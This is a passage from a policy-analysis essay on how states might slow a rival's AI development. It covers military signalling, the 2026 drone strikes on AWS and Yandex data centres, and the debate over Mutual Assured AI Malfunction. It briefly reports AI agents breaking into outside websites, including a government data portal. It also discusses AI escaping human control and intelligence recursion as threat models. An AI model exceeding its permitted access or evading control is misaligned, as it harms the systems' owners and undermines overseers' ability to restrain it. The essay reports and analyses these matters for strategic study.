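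Governments can also tie their hands, according to Reiter, through alliance treaties, brinkmanship and the deployment of small forces. The roughly 28,500 American troops in South Korea could not defeat a North Korean invasion alone, but their deaths would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds costs that a state pays in instalments, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, and costs that it can partly recover by following through, such as the cost of a bomb shelter, which is wasted unless war comes. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when their costs were high, but recoverable costs could work even when they were low.

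### Signals about Taiwan, and about AI

China has held a series of large exercises around Taiwan since August 2022. These cost money and give Chinese forces practice for a real operation, so they sink costs and tie hands. An exercise far from any likely war zone would be closer to a pure sunk cost. Frequent exercises become less informative as other governments come to expect them, and a blockade could begin under cover of one.

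China has also declared a red line. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. Beijing decides when they are exhausted, so the law leaves it wide discretion not to act. The United States has kept even more discretion by usually declining to say whether it would fight for Taiwan. This avoids committing Washington to a war it may not want, but makes American support less certain.

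No government has publicly moved forces or declared a red line to stop a rival from developing AI. China's military exercises around Taiwan threaten the main source of advanced AI chips, but China says they concern sovereignty. Iran has come closest, though its threat was over how the United States uses AI in war rather than over the US lead in AI. In October 2026 the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and companies in the Gulf to give AI firms "No finance, equity, land, and energy" if those firms helped attack Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

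A red line about AI development would also be hard to draw. A new capability may appear inside a data centre that has looked the same for months, whereas everyone can see a fleet cross the Taiwan Strait. If the two sides disagree about whether the rival has crossed the line, the government that drew it may have to either launch an attack that seems unprovoked or back down and look weak.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

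Iran's warning was credible because it had already hit data centres. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, in retaliation for a joint American and Israeli campaign. According to an analysis republished by Georgia Tech, this was the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*.

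AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more separate data centres, so that one zone can take over if a fire or power cut disables another. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this backup failed in the UAE because the strikes disabled two of the three zones at once. Customers lost access to rented processors, storage and databases. Three large Emirati banks and two payment platforms reported outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem went down. AWS told customers to move to regions outside the Middle East, but some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally take their data abroad.

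The expected recovery time kept growing. On 2 March AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 30 April Amazon said it would take several months. By then a second Bahrain zone had failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore access to data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, so their interruptions were much shorter.

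Amazon has not published the total cost. Waiving all March usage charges in both regions cost it an estimated $150 million. That is less than 0.1% of the $220 billion Amazon has committed to infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Amazon data centre in Bahrain to identify the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. AWS declined to comment on this (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But the United States requires cloud companies to keep military data in the country or on its own bases unless they get special authorisation. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps its classified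 and sensitive government work in the United States. Iran may therefore have hit sites that had little to do with the war.

It is also doubtful that Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site. AWS reported only a nearby explosion, and Iran had reason to present a near miss as a success. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and some hit airports and hotels. The Georgia Tech analysis suggests that the data centres may have been targets of opportunity, or that Iran wanted to punish the UAE for its American ties.

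Iranian state media announced on 31 March that Iran would target American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia. EnterpriseAM counted 18 companies on the list, including the Emirati AI company G42. A drone reportedly hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iran claimed an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai on 2 April.

These threats were credible, but they have not yet worked as coercion. Work continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf, despite sharply higher insurance costs. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that the UAE moved closer to Washington, which eased its chip rules for the country in July. The UAE is also considering dispersing its largest planned AI site and using underground facilities, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.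 Iran may still change investors' minds if it keeps attacking, and Bahrain reported intercepting more Iranian aerial attacks in November.

The strikes are good evidence that a few drones can close a regional cloud site for more than six months and that backups in the same region may fail together, but they are weak evidence that such attacks can slow the leading AI power. Mehr News' *زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی در سایه جنگ؛ چالش تازه کشورهای حاشیه خلیج فارس* (AI infrastructure in the shadow of war: a new challenge for the Gulf states) cites an estimate that the Middle East has about 3% of the world's operating data-centre capacity. There is no public evidence that the strikes interrupted training of a leading model, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

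### Drone strikes on Yandex in Russia

Strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex in October 2026 come closer to an attack on a training centre inside a nuclear-armed state. On 8 October a Ukrainian drone attack started a fire at the company's data centre in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The site housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Drones then disabled several modules at another Yandex site in Kaluga, which has a grid connection of up to 49 megawatts, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*.

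The attacks disrupted taxis, food delivery, banking, email and government services, but did much less lasting harm to AI. On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The supercomputers were not yet back online, so the two from Sasovo had probably been idle for at least 18 days. Outsiders have not confirmed the company's account. By 10 November Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and had given up on recovering the other 2.84%, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers with automated backups lost no data.

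The attackers may not have meant to hurt Russian AI. The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that the plant may have been the intended target. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strike but described Ukraine's response as "mirror-like". Russia had hit at least eight major data centres in Kyiv since late September.

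Russia's nuclear weapons did not prevent these attacks. In November 2024 Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine so that a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border could justify nuclear use, but it could ignore this threshold with little consequence. On the night of the Sasovo strike, Russia's defence ministry claimed to have intercepted 399 Ukrainian drones, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026).

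But Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so attacking one more kind of target did little to escalate it. A peacetime strike on an American or Chinese training centre would start a war between nuclear powers. The United States said in a 2018 policy review that it might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure. A president might well not carry out that threat over a data centre, but the attacker would have to take that risk. The victim would also value the training centre far more than Moscow valued Yandex's computers.

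### The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

Bombing nuclear programmes has delayed them by very different amounts, and the effect of even the best-known raid is disputed. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never replaced it and so lost its most likely source of plutonium. But Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources to argue that the raid triggered a new, secret weapons programme. The programme pursued uranium enrichment, which was harder and slower than the plutonium route, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

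Defenders of the raid can accept much of this. Saddam Hussein might have decided to build a bomb anyway, and a working reactor would have made it easier. Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. The raid may have delayed the earliest date Iraq could have had a bomb while making Saddam more determined to get one. Nobody can reliably estimate the net effect in years, because it depends on what he would have ordered if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

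In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that American officials described as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but international inspectors concluded in 2011 that it very likely was. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it, so the delay to its nuclear program has lasted 19 years, though Syria's civil war probably explains much of that. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, since Syria never had to admit what it had lost.

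The results in Iran are less clear. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Iran suspended cooperation with them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again about eight months later, so it is impossible to observe how quickly Iran would have recovered from the first attack. The attackers evidently did not think the first attack had solved their problem.

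The United States considered a similar attack on China before its first nuclear test. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but Moscow was not interested. A State Department study the next year found that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance too little to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation. China tested a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the device used enriched uranium, so an attack meant to stop plutonium production might have missed the facilities that produced the bomb's fuel.

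In 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. China agreed to border talks soon afterwards, and the Soviet Union never carried out the strike. This threat may be a better precedent for AI than any of the raids, because it was made against a nuclear-armed state. It helped Moscow get negotiations but did not stop China from building more weapons.

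*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked or seriously considered attacking nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. It finds that states were more likely to do so if they had a history of violent conflict with the state developing nuclear technology, if that state was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and have divergent interests, so two of these conditions hold whichever of them is the target. The third holds only if China is the target, because the United States is not highly autocratic.

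The study's finding does not mean that an American attack on Chinese AI is likely. The study counts serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks, so it is better at identifying which states are tempted to attack than which will do so. It also covers attacks on states without nuclear weapons.

The raids on Iraq and Syria worked as well as they did partly because each country's best route to plutonium was one large reactor, which it could not easily replace without foreign help. A leading AI power has many data centres, and a copy of a model can survive in any of them. Its supply of new chips is more like those reactors, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

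### A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it

A blockade of Taiwan could stop its chip exports almost at once. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, so a long blockade would also stop its chip factories. Plants elsewhere could not quickly make up the loss, so American AI companies could add few new processors and might have to choose between training models and serving customers.

China would suffer too. It imports large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan for its phones, cars and factories, and a war would probably also bring sanctions and disrupt shipping. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated the loss of output in the first year:

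| Scenario | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| War involving the United States | 10.2% | 40% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

In both scenarios, China loses about two and a half times as large a share of its economy as the United States does. These are rough estimates, because no modern economy has lost anything like Taiwan's chip industry. They also measure total economic output, and China could lose more output than the United States while gaining ground in AI.

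Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and adds 100 a year, while the rival has 20 and adds 20. After two years the leader would have 300 and the rival 60, a ratio of five to one. If a blockade cut the leader's yearly additions to 20 and the rival's to 10, the leader would have 140 and the rival 40, a ratio of 3.5 to one. The rival would have narrowed the gap but still be well behind, with less computing power than in peacetime. These numbers are invented, and the result would change if sanctions kept Chinese chip factories from getting spare parts.

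Capturing the factories would probably not give China the lead either. The factories need foreign machines, software, chemicals and maintenance, as well as engineers willing to run them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. China could still cut the United States off from Taiwan's output, even if it could not use that output itself.

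Some people think this shared dependence deters war, and call it Taiwan's "silicon shield". American export controls may have weakened it, since China has less to lose if it can't buy the best chips made in Taiwan. Progress in Chinese chipmaking would weaken it further. New factories in the United States could also make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan, though they would reduce what China could achieve with a blockade. But Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so chips are unlikely to be its main reason for going to war, though they could affect when it acts and what it expects to lose.

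### Military force on the five criteria

A strike can shut down a data centre the same night, faster than any trade restriction or sabotage that still requires preparation, but planning and moving forces may take weeks or months. A blockade of Taiwan would take longer than a strike to affect AI.

How long an attack delays the leader depends on what the leader can replace. Amazon's damaged sites have been out of service for months, yet the American AI effort continued. Destroying several of the leader's largest training centres would probably delay it by many months, and losing Taiwan's chips could set back the growth of its computing power by years. The attacker's net gain would be smaller than these estimates if the war that followed also damaged its own programme.

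Exercises and deployments must be visible to have any effect. A large strike is visible whether or not the attacker wants it to be, although both sides can sometimes avoid acknowledging it, as Israel did by staying silent about its strike in Syria. That would be much harder if live television showed a well-known American data centre burning.

Unlike a strike, a military exercise or naval deployment can be reversed. Threats can be harder to withdraw, because a leader may make a threat believable by committing to it in a way that makes backing down more damaging.

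An attack on the leader's territory carries the greatest risk of escalation of all the hostile options. Strikes on data centres in allied countries are less dangerous but could still bring the leader into a war, and a blockade of Taiwan could do so within days. Even a military exercise can be dangerous if the other side mistakes it for preparations to attack and strikes first.

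## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A threat that works is preferable to an attack, because the rival gives up its project and nobody has to strike it. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds.

### How the regime would work

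Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A state with thousands of AI researchers working around the clock might extend its lead so far that nobody could catch up. It might also lose control of the systems they build. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop a recursion even if they trust the government behind it.

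Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder that begins with espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building. Covert sabotage, such as Stuxnet, comes next, followed by cyberattacks that the attacker no longer tries to hide. They place physical attacks on data centres a step higher but think these would probably be unnecessary. The top step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. A state that climbs one step at a time gives its rival several chances to stop.

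Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating out of control. States would tell each other in advance which projects would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also try to distinguish dangerous research from ordinary use, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. Inspectors could check compliance, perhaps one day with AI systems that examine a data centre and report whether it breaks the rules without revealing its owner's secrets.

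MAIM sometimes conflicts with ordinary security advice, because it works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable. Oscar Delaney of IAPS points out that a supporter of MAIM might not want AI companies to reach the fifth and highest level of security. If security stayed below that level, rivals could keep watching a project and disrupt it by cyberattack, without missiles. But they could also steal the model and perhaps start a recursion of their own.

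It is unclear whether MAIM is supposed to exist already. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they say they expect it to become the default regime. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper blurs a prediction with a recommendation. A commenter on their essay who defended the paper conceded that it could have been clearer, and interpreted the prediction as being that states can cripple each other's AI projects and have reasons to do so. That is much easier to defend than the claim that the threat already changes what anyone builds.

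### The argument in three premises

Delaney's reconstruction for IAPS assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though the roles could be reversed:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage or attack American AI to prevent it.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

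If all three are true, the United States won't develop superintelligence alone. Delaney separates this prediction from the recommendation that the two countries develop AI slowly together while the threat of sabotage remains.

He gives the premises probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. Their product is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But he counts the second premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so by his own figures the chance of such a delay is about 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% is better read as the chance that sabotage causes such a delay and also makes the United States back down.

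This calculation also leaves out the best outcome of deterrence, in which the United States never races because it expects sabotage, and China never has to attack. Delaney mentions that possibility but doesn't estimate it separately. His figures are one analyst's judgements, more useful for showing where the argument could fail than for predicting what will happen.

### Seeing the danger in time

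China would have little reason to attack if it expected to remain only a few months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, could turn a short lead into a very large one. If automation made research ten times faster, a country that reached this point three months before its rival would make as much progress in those three months as it would previously have made in 30.

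In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, rather than in such a leap. He argues that discoveries will still need testing and manufacturing will still take time. He concedes that what governments believe matters at least as much as whether he is right, but says Chinese experts don't currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

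Hendrycks and Khoja think that security services will recognise the stakes, and that they need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare to disrupt it. That is probably true, but security services prepare for many things that political leaders never order, and MAIM depends on leaders who would risk a war.

Even a worried government might not know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, a strong model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Rivals could not have judged this progress by counting chips, because R1 had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Research is also spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Governments may hide their progress or lie about it, and a spy who gets close enough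 to judge a project may be able to steal it.

A state could therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project, and reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Suppose that 5% of the projects an intelligence agency watches are recursions. If the agency detects 90% of those but also flags 10% of harmless projects, about two-thirds of the projects it flags will be harmless. If it demanded stronger evidence, it might flag only 1% of harmless projects but detect only 60% of recursions. About three-quarters of the projects it flagged would then be recursions, but it would miss 40% of all recursions.

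Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve it. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks it might take only days or weeks. If it took months, a state that already had access to its rival's networks could probably respond, but one that still had to break in might not. Inspections would help most, but two governments that distrust each other would first have to agree to them.

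### Where to draw the line

Gradual progress also makes a red line easy to evade. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a developer takes many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A laboratory might automate 60% of its research, then 70%, then 80%, and its rival might put off acting each time until the next step.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line a rival shouldn't cross, and reject "AGI" as too vague. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks don't make the limits clear, early and limited sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

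The power grid is weak evidence that a vague line deters, since other countries have many reasons not to attack it. It is also an easier case, because a state that blacks out a country knows it has done something hostile, while a laboratory that automates more of its research is doing what every competitor does. A vague line can still discourage a developer from going far beyond it, but it is less useful for deciding exactly when to attack.

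Sabotage meant as a warning also has to be recognisable as an attack, and the victim has to understand which activity provoked it. Meeting those conditions gives up much of the secrecy that made covert sabotage less dangerous than open attack. This is true even if, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, MAIM doesn't depend on attribution because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer who doesn't know who would carry it out.

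### What an attack would achieve

Critics also doubt that an attack would delay a determined developer for long. Wildeford and Delaney note that the developer could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or put new sites underground. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. They add that the chip supply chain is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that the leader could have spent on research. The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres show that such sites are easy to damage, but also that a company with many sites elsewhere can keep working.

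In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argue that a state threatened with sabotage may continue its AI programme and hope that the attack never comes or doesn't work, because giving in would also mean losing the programme.

Suppose that completing the project is worth 10 to the leader and abandoning it is worth nothing. A successful attack would end the project and destroy equipment worth 1. The leader does better to continue unless it thinks the chance of a successful attack is above 91%, and few saboteurs could promise that. If it could instead develop AI more slowly under an agreement worth 4 to it, a 55% chance of a successful attack would be enough to make it stop racing.

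The threat therefore works much better if the leader can keep something valuable by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for this by reserving the most severe threats for a recursion, so developers can still use less risky methods. Delaney adds that the United States would be more likely to slow down if China did too. If China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would probably retaliate.

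Timing may be a harder problem. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could use it to block an attack. If he is right, a rival has to act early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

### Whether the threat would cause a war

A threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it would accept the risk of retaliation. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that an unopposed American project would end its independence, and thinks nuclear war would be three times as bad as losing its independence. If an attack would cut the chance to 25%, China should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 8%. If a quieter operation would cut it only to 45%, the acceptable risk falls to less than 2%. However, a stronger attack also creates a greater risk of war.

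Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Delaney is more willing to believe that China would act, particularly if it were already fighting the United States over Taiwan. Gradual escalation would help convince Washington that China was serious, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

The RAND critics fear that MAIM could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Mazarr says each government would watch the other's AI with growing suspicion while threatening to attack over ambiguous evidence, which he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to dominate everyone through superintelligence is the real aggression, and that the threat of sabotage is self-defence.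 They argue that states would have an incentive to attack even without MAIM, and that MAIM would set rules for doing so.

A state doesn't need a doctrine to fear a rival's rise, and Fearon's declining state would consider an attack without one. But a public doctrine also limits a government's choices. A president who had promised to stop any recursion would find it harder to wait for better evidence, especially if political opponents were asking why the government hadn't responded when a rival crossed the line. MAIM would make war less likely only if clearer warnings prevented more mistakes than these commitments caused.

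Arnold also describes the danger that each side might attack because it expects the other to attack first. This is less convincing than it was for nuclear missiles, because a nuclear first strike might destroy the weapons the victim would use to retaliate, whereas wrecking China's data centres would not stop Chinese hackers or missiles from attacking American data centres. The pressure to strike first would be greater if AI systems in China's data centres were running its cyberattacks or defences.

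### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive and destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and doubt that MAIM shares them.

| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
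| A launch is an unmistakable red line | AI advances gradually | A recursion can be the line, and some vagueness is tolerable |
| States can see missiles coming | Developers could hide or disperse a project | Current data centres are hard to hide, and inspections could help |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | The risk of sabotage deters even if its source is unknown |
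| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | They might not survive an attack by advanced AI | Sabotage comes before a project succeeds, so MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild | Protection is slow and expensive |
| Weapons don't launch themselves | AI might escape human control | This gives even allies a reason to oppose a recursion |
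| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think this way yet | Ideas change, and MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Several of the answers rely on MAIM being a different kind of deterrence from MAD. Under MAD, a state threatens to punish an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to make a rival's AI project fail. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison than MAD.

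The comparison with Iran does little to support deterrence by threatened sabotage. Sabotage and years of threats did not persuade Iran to stop its nuclear program, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A threat against the United States or China would be more dangerous to carry out and so harder to believe.

### Resilience and restraint instead of threats

The AGI Rideout strategy would make attacking American AI less worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines. Neither superpower could expect to destroy all of the other's submarines, so neither had much to gain by striking first. The equivalent for AI might include spare data centres, disconnected backups and more than one source of chips. The strategy's other half, countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces, would make falling behind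 less dangerous.

Frelinger and Mueller want these preparations to be useful whatever course AI takes, so their strategy doesn't depend on noticing a breakthrough in time. This is a large advantage over MAIM. But the strategy's defences might fail against a superintelligence, and protecting data centres would not help control the AI inside them.

Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for attacks or accidents. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for this promise alone to be enough.

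Supporters of MAIM could see such preparations as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardens its AI projects and refuses transparency and negotiation would confirm its hostile intentions. The Cold War supports both views. The superpowers protected their missiles, but in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty they agreed to leave most of their territory undefended so that each could still retaliate. The effect of protecting AI on stability depends on whether a data centre is more like a submarine, which lets its owner survive an attack, or a national missile shield, which might let its owner attack safely. A project that could soon produce a decisive advantage would look more like the shield.

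Promises would be more convincing if the United States limited what its AI could do. Delaney suggests a rule that American models must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a new AI that lacks the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a limit. China would also need a way to check that the American military was using the version China had inspected.

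Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its projects and hides their progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without clear limits. It would keep an American victory possible, but it would also give China most of the reasons to attack that the other proposals try to remove.

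Delaney thinks the choice depends on three judgements: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future dominated by the United States would be than one it shared with China. Someone might accept some risk of war to slow the race if they think safety research needs many more years, but would not if they think the technical problem is nearly solved.

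### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have not publicly discussed anything like MAIM. Their first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, made little progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

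Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are limited to systems far beyond human ability.

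Before Trump's trip to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would share ways of testing advanced models and keeping humans in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also wanted a channel through which each side could quickly warn the other about serious incidents. As of 17 November, there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two sides had publicly agreed only to talk and, in principle, to set up the channel.

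An incident channel could keep a government from mistaking an accidental AI intrusion for a deliberate attack, a mistake that MAIM would make more dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure wasn't deliberate. A prompt warning with technical details that the other side could check would help. A denial alone would be unconvincing, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it.

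Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled partly on talks between the US and Chinese armed forces about safety at sea. Such arrangements can easily break down. China suspended the military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

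None of the publicly announced plans would limit automated AI research, define what would provoke sabotage or let inspectors into data centres. These plans are closer to Mazarr's reassurance than to MAIM. Chan, quoted by The Straits Times, considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The Carnegie Endowment opposes trading access to chips for Chinese safety commitments, a position that would rule out one of the few things Washington could offer in return for limits.

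### What would show that governments behave this way

A lack of sabotage wouldn't show that MAIM works, because it could mean either that the threat has deterred everyone or that nobody has made one. Better evidence would be a government that delayed or limited an AI project because it feared sabotage, as shown by internal documents or by officials with no reason to exaggerate the danger. Public explanations would be less reliable because, as Delaney notes, the United States might give way to a threat but claim that it slowed down over its own safety concerns.

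The pattern of attacks could also provide evidence for MAIM. The evidence would be strong if a state warned its rival against a particular kind of research, sabotaged the project when the research continued, and stopped when the rival did, especially if the two were otherwise at peace. The attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Russia don't fit this pattern, because they happened during wars and had no known connection to a dangerous advance in AI. Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure show that China can disrupt it, but the reported warning was about Taiwan rather than AI.

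The clearest evidence against MAIM would be a recursion that a capable rival knew about and did nothing to stop. If the rival didn't know about it, its inaction would support Arnold's objection instead. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. Those plans suggest that the threat does not yet deter the companies, though they may change their plans if a government makes it explicit.

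## How wedge strategies divide alliances

A wedge strategy targets the leading power's partners, whereas sabotage and threats target the leader. The partners usually have less at stake in the leader's plans and may stand aside if offered enough in return. *Trends and Future Prospects in the Study of Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2024), a review of the research, defines wedge strategies as attempts to prevent, break up or weaken a threatening or blocking alliance. The theory comes mostly from studies of military alliances, especially those of the two world wars and the Cold War.

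### A bidding war with three sides

In a wedge strategy, one state (the divider) tries to weaken an alliance by separating one member (the target) from another that it wants to isolate (the main enemy). Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argued that the wedge strategies likely to have large effects use selective accommodation, offering concessions to the target while withholding them from the main enemy. A state on the defensive can use it to placate a lesser threat and concentrate on a greater one, and an expansionist state can use it on countries that might otherwise join forces to stop it.

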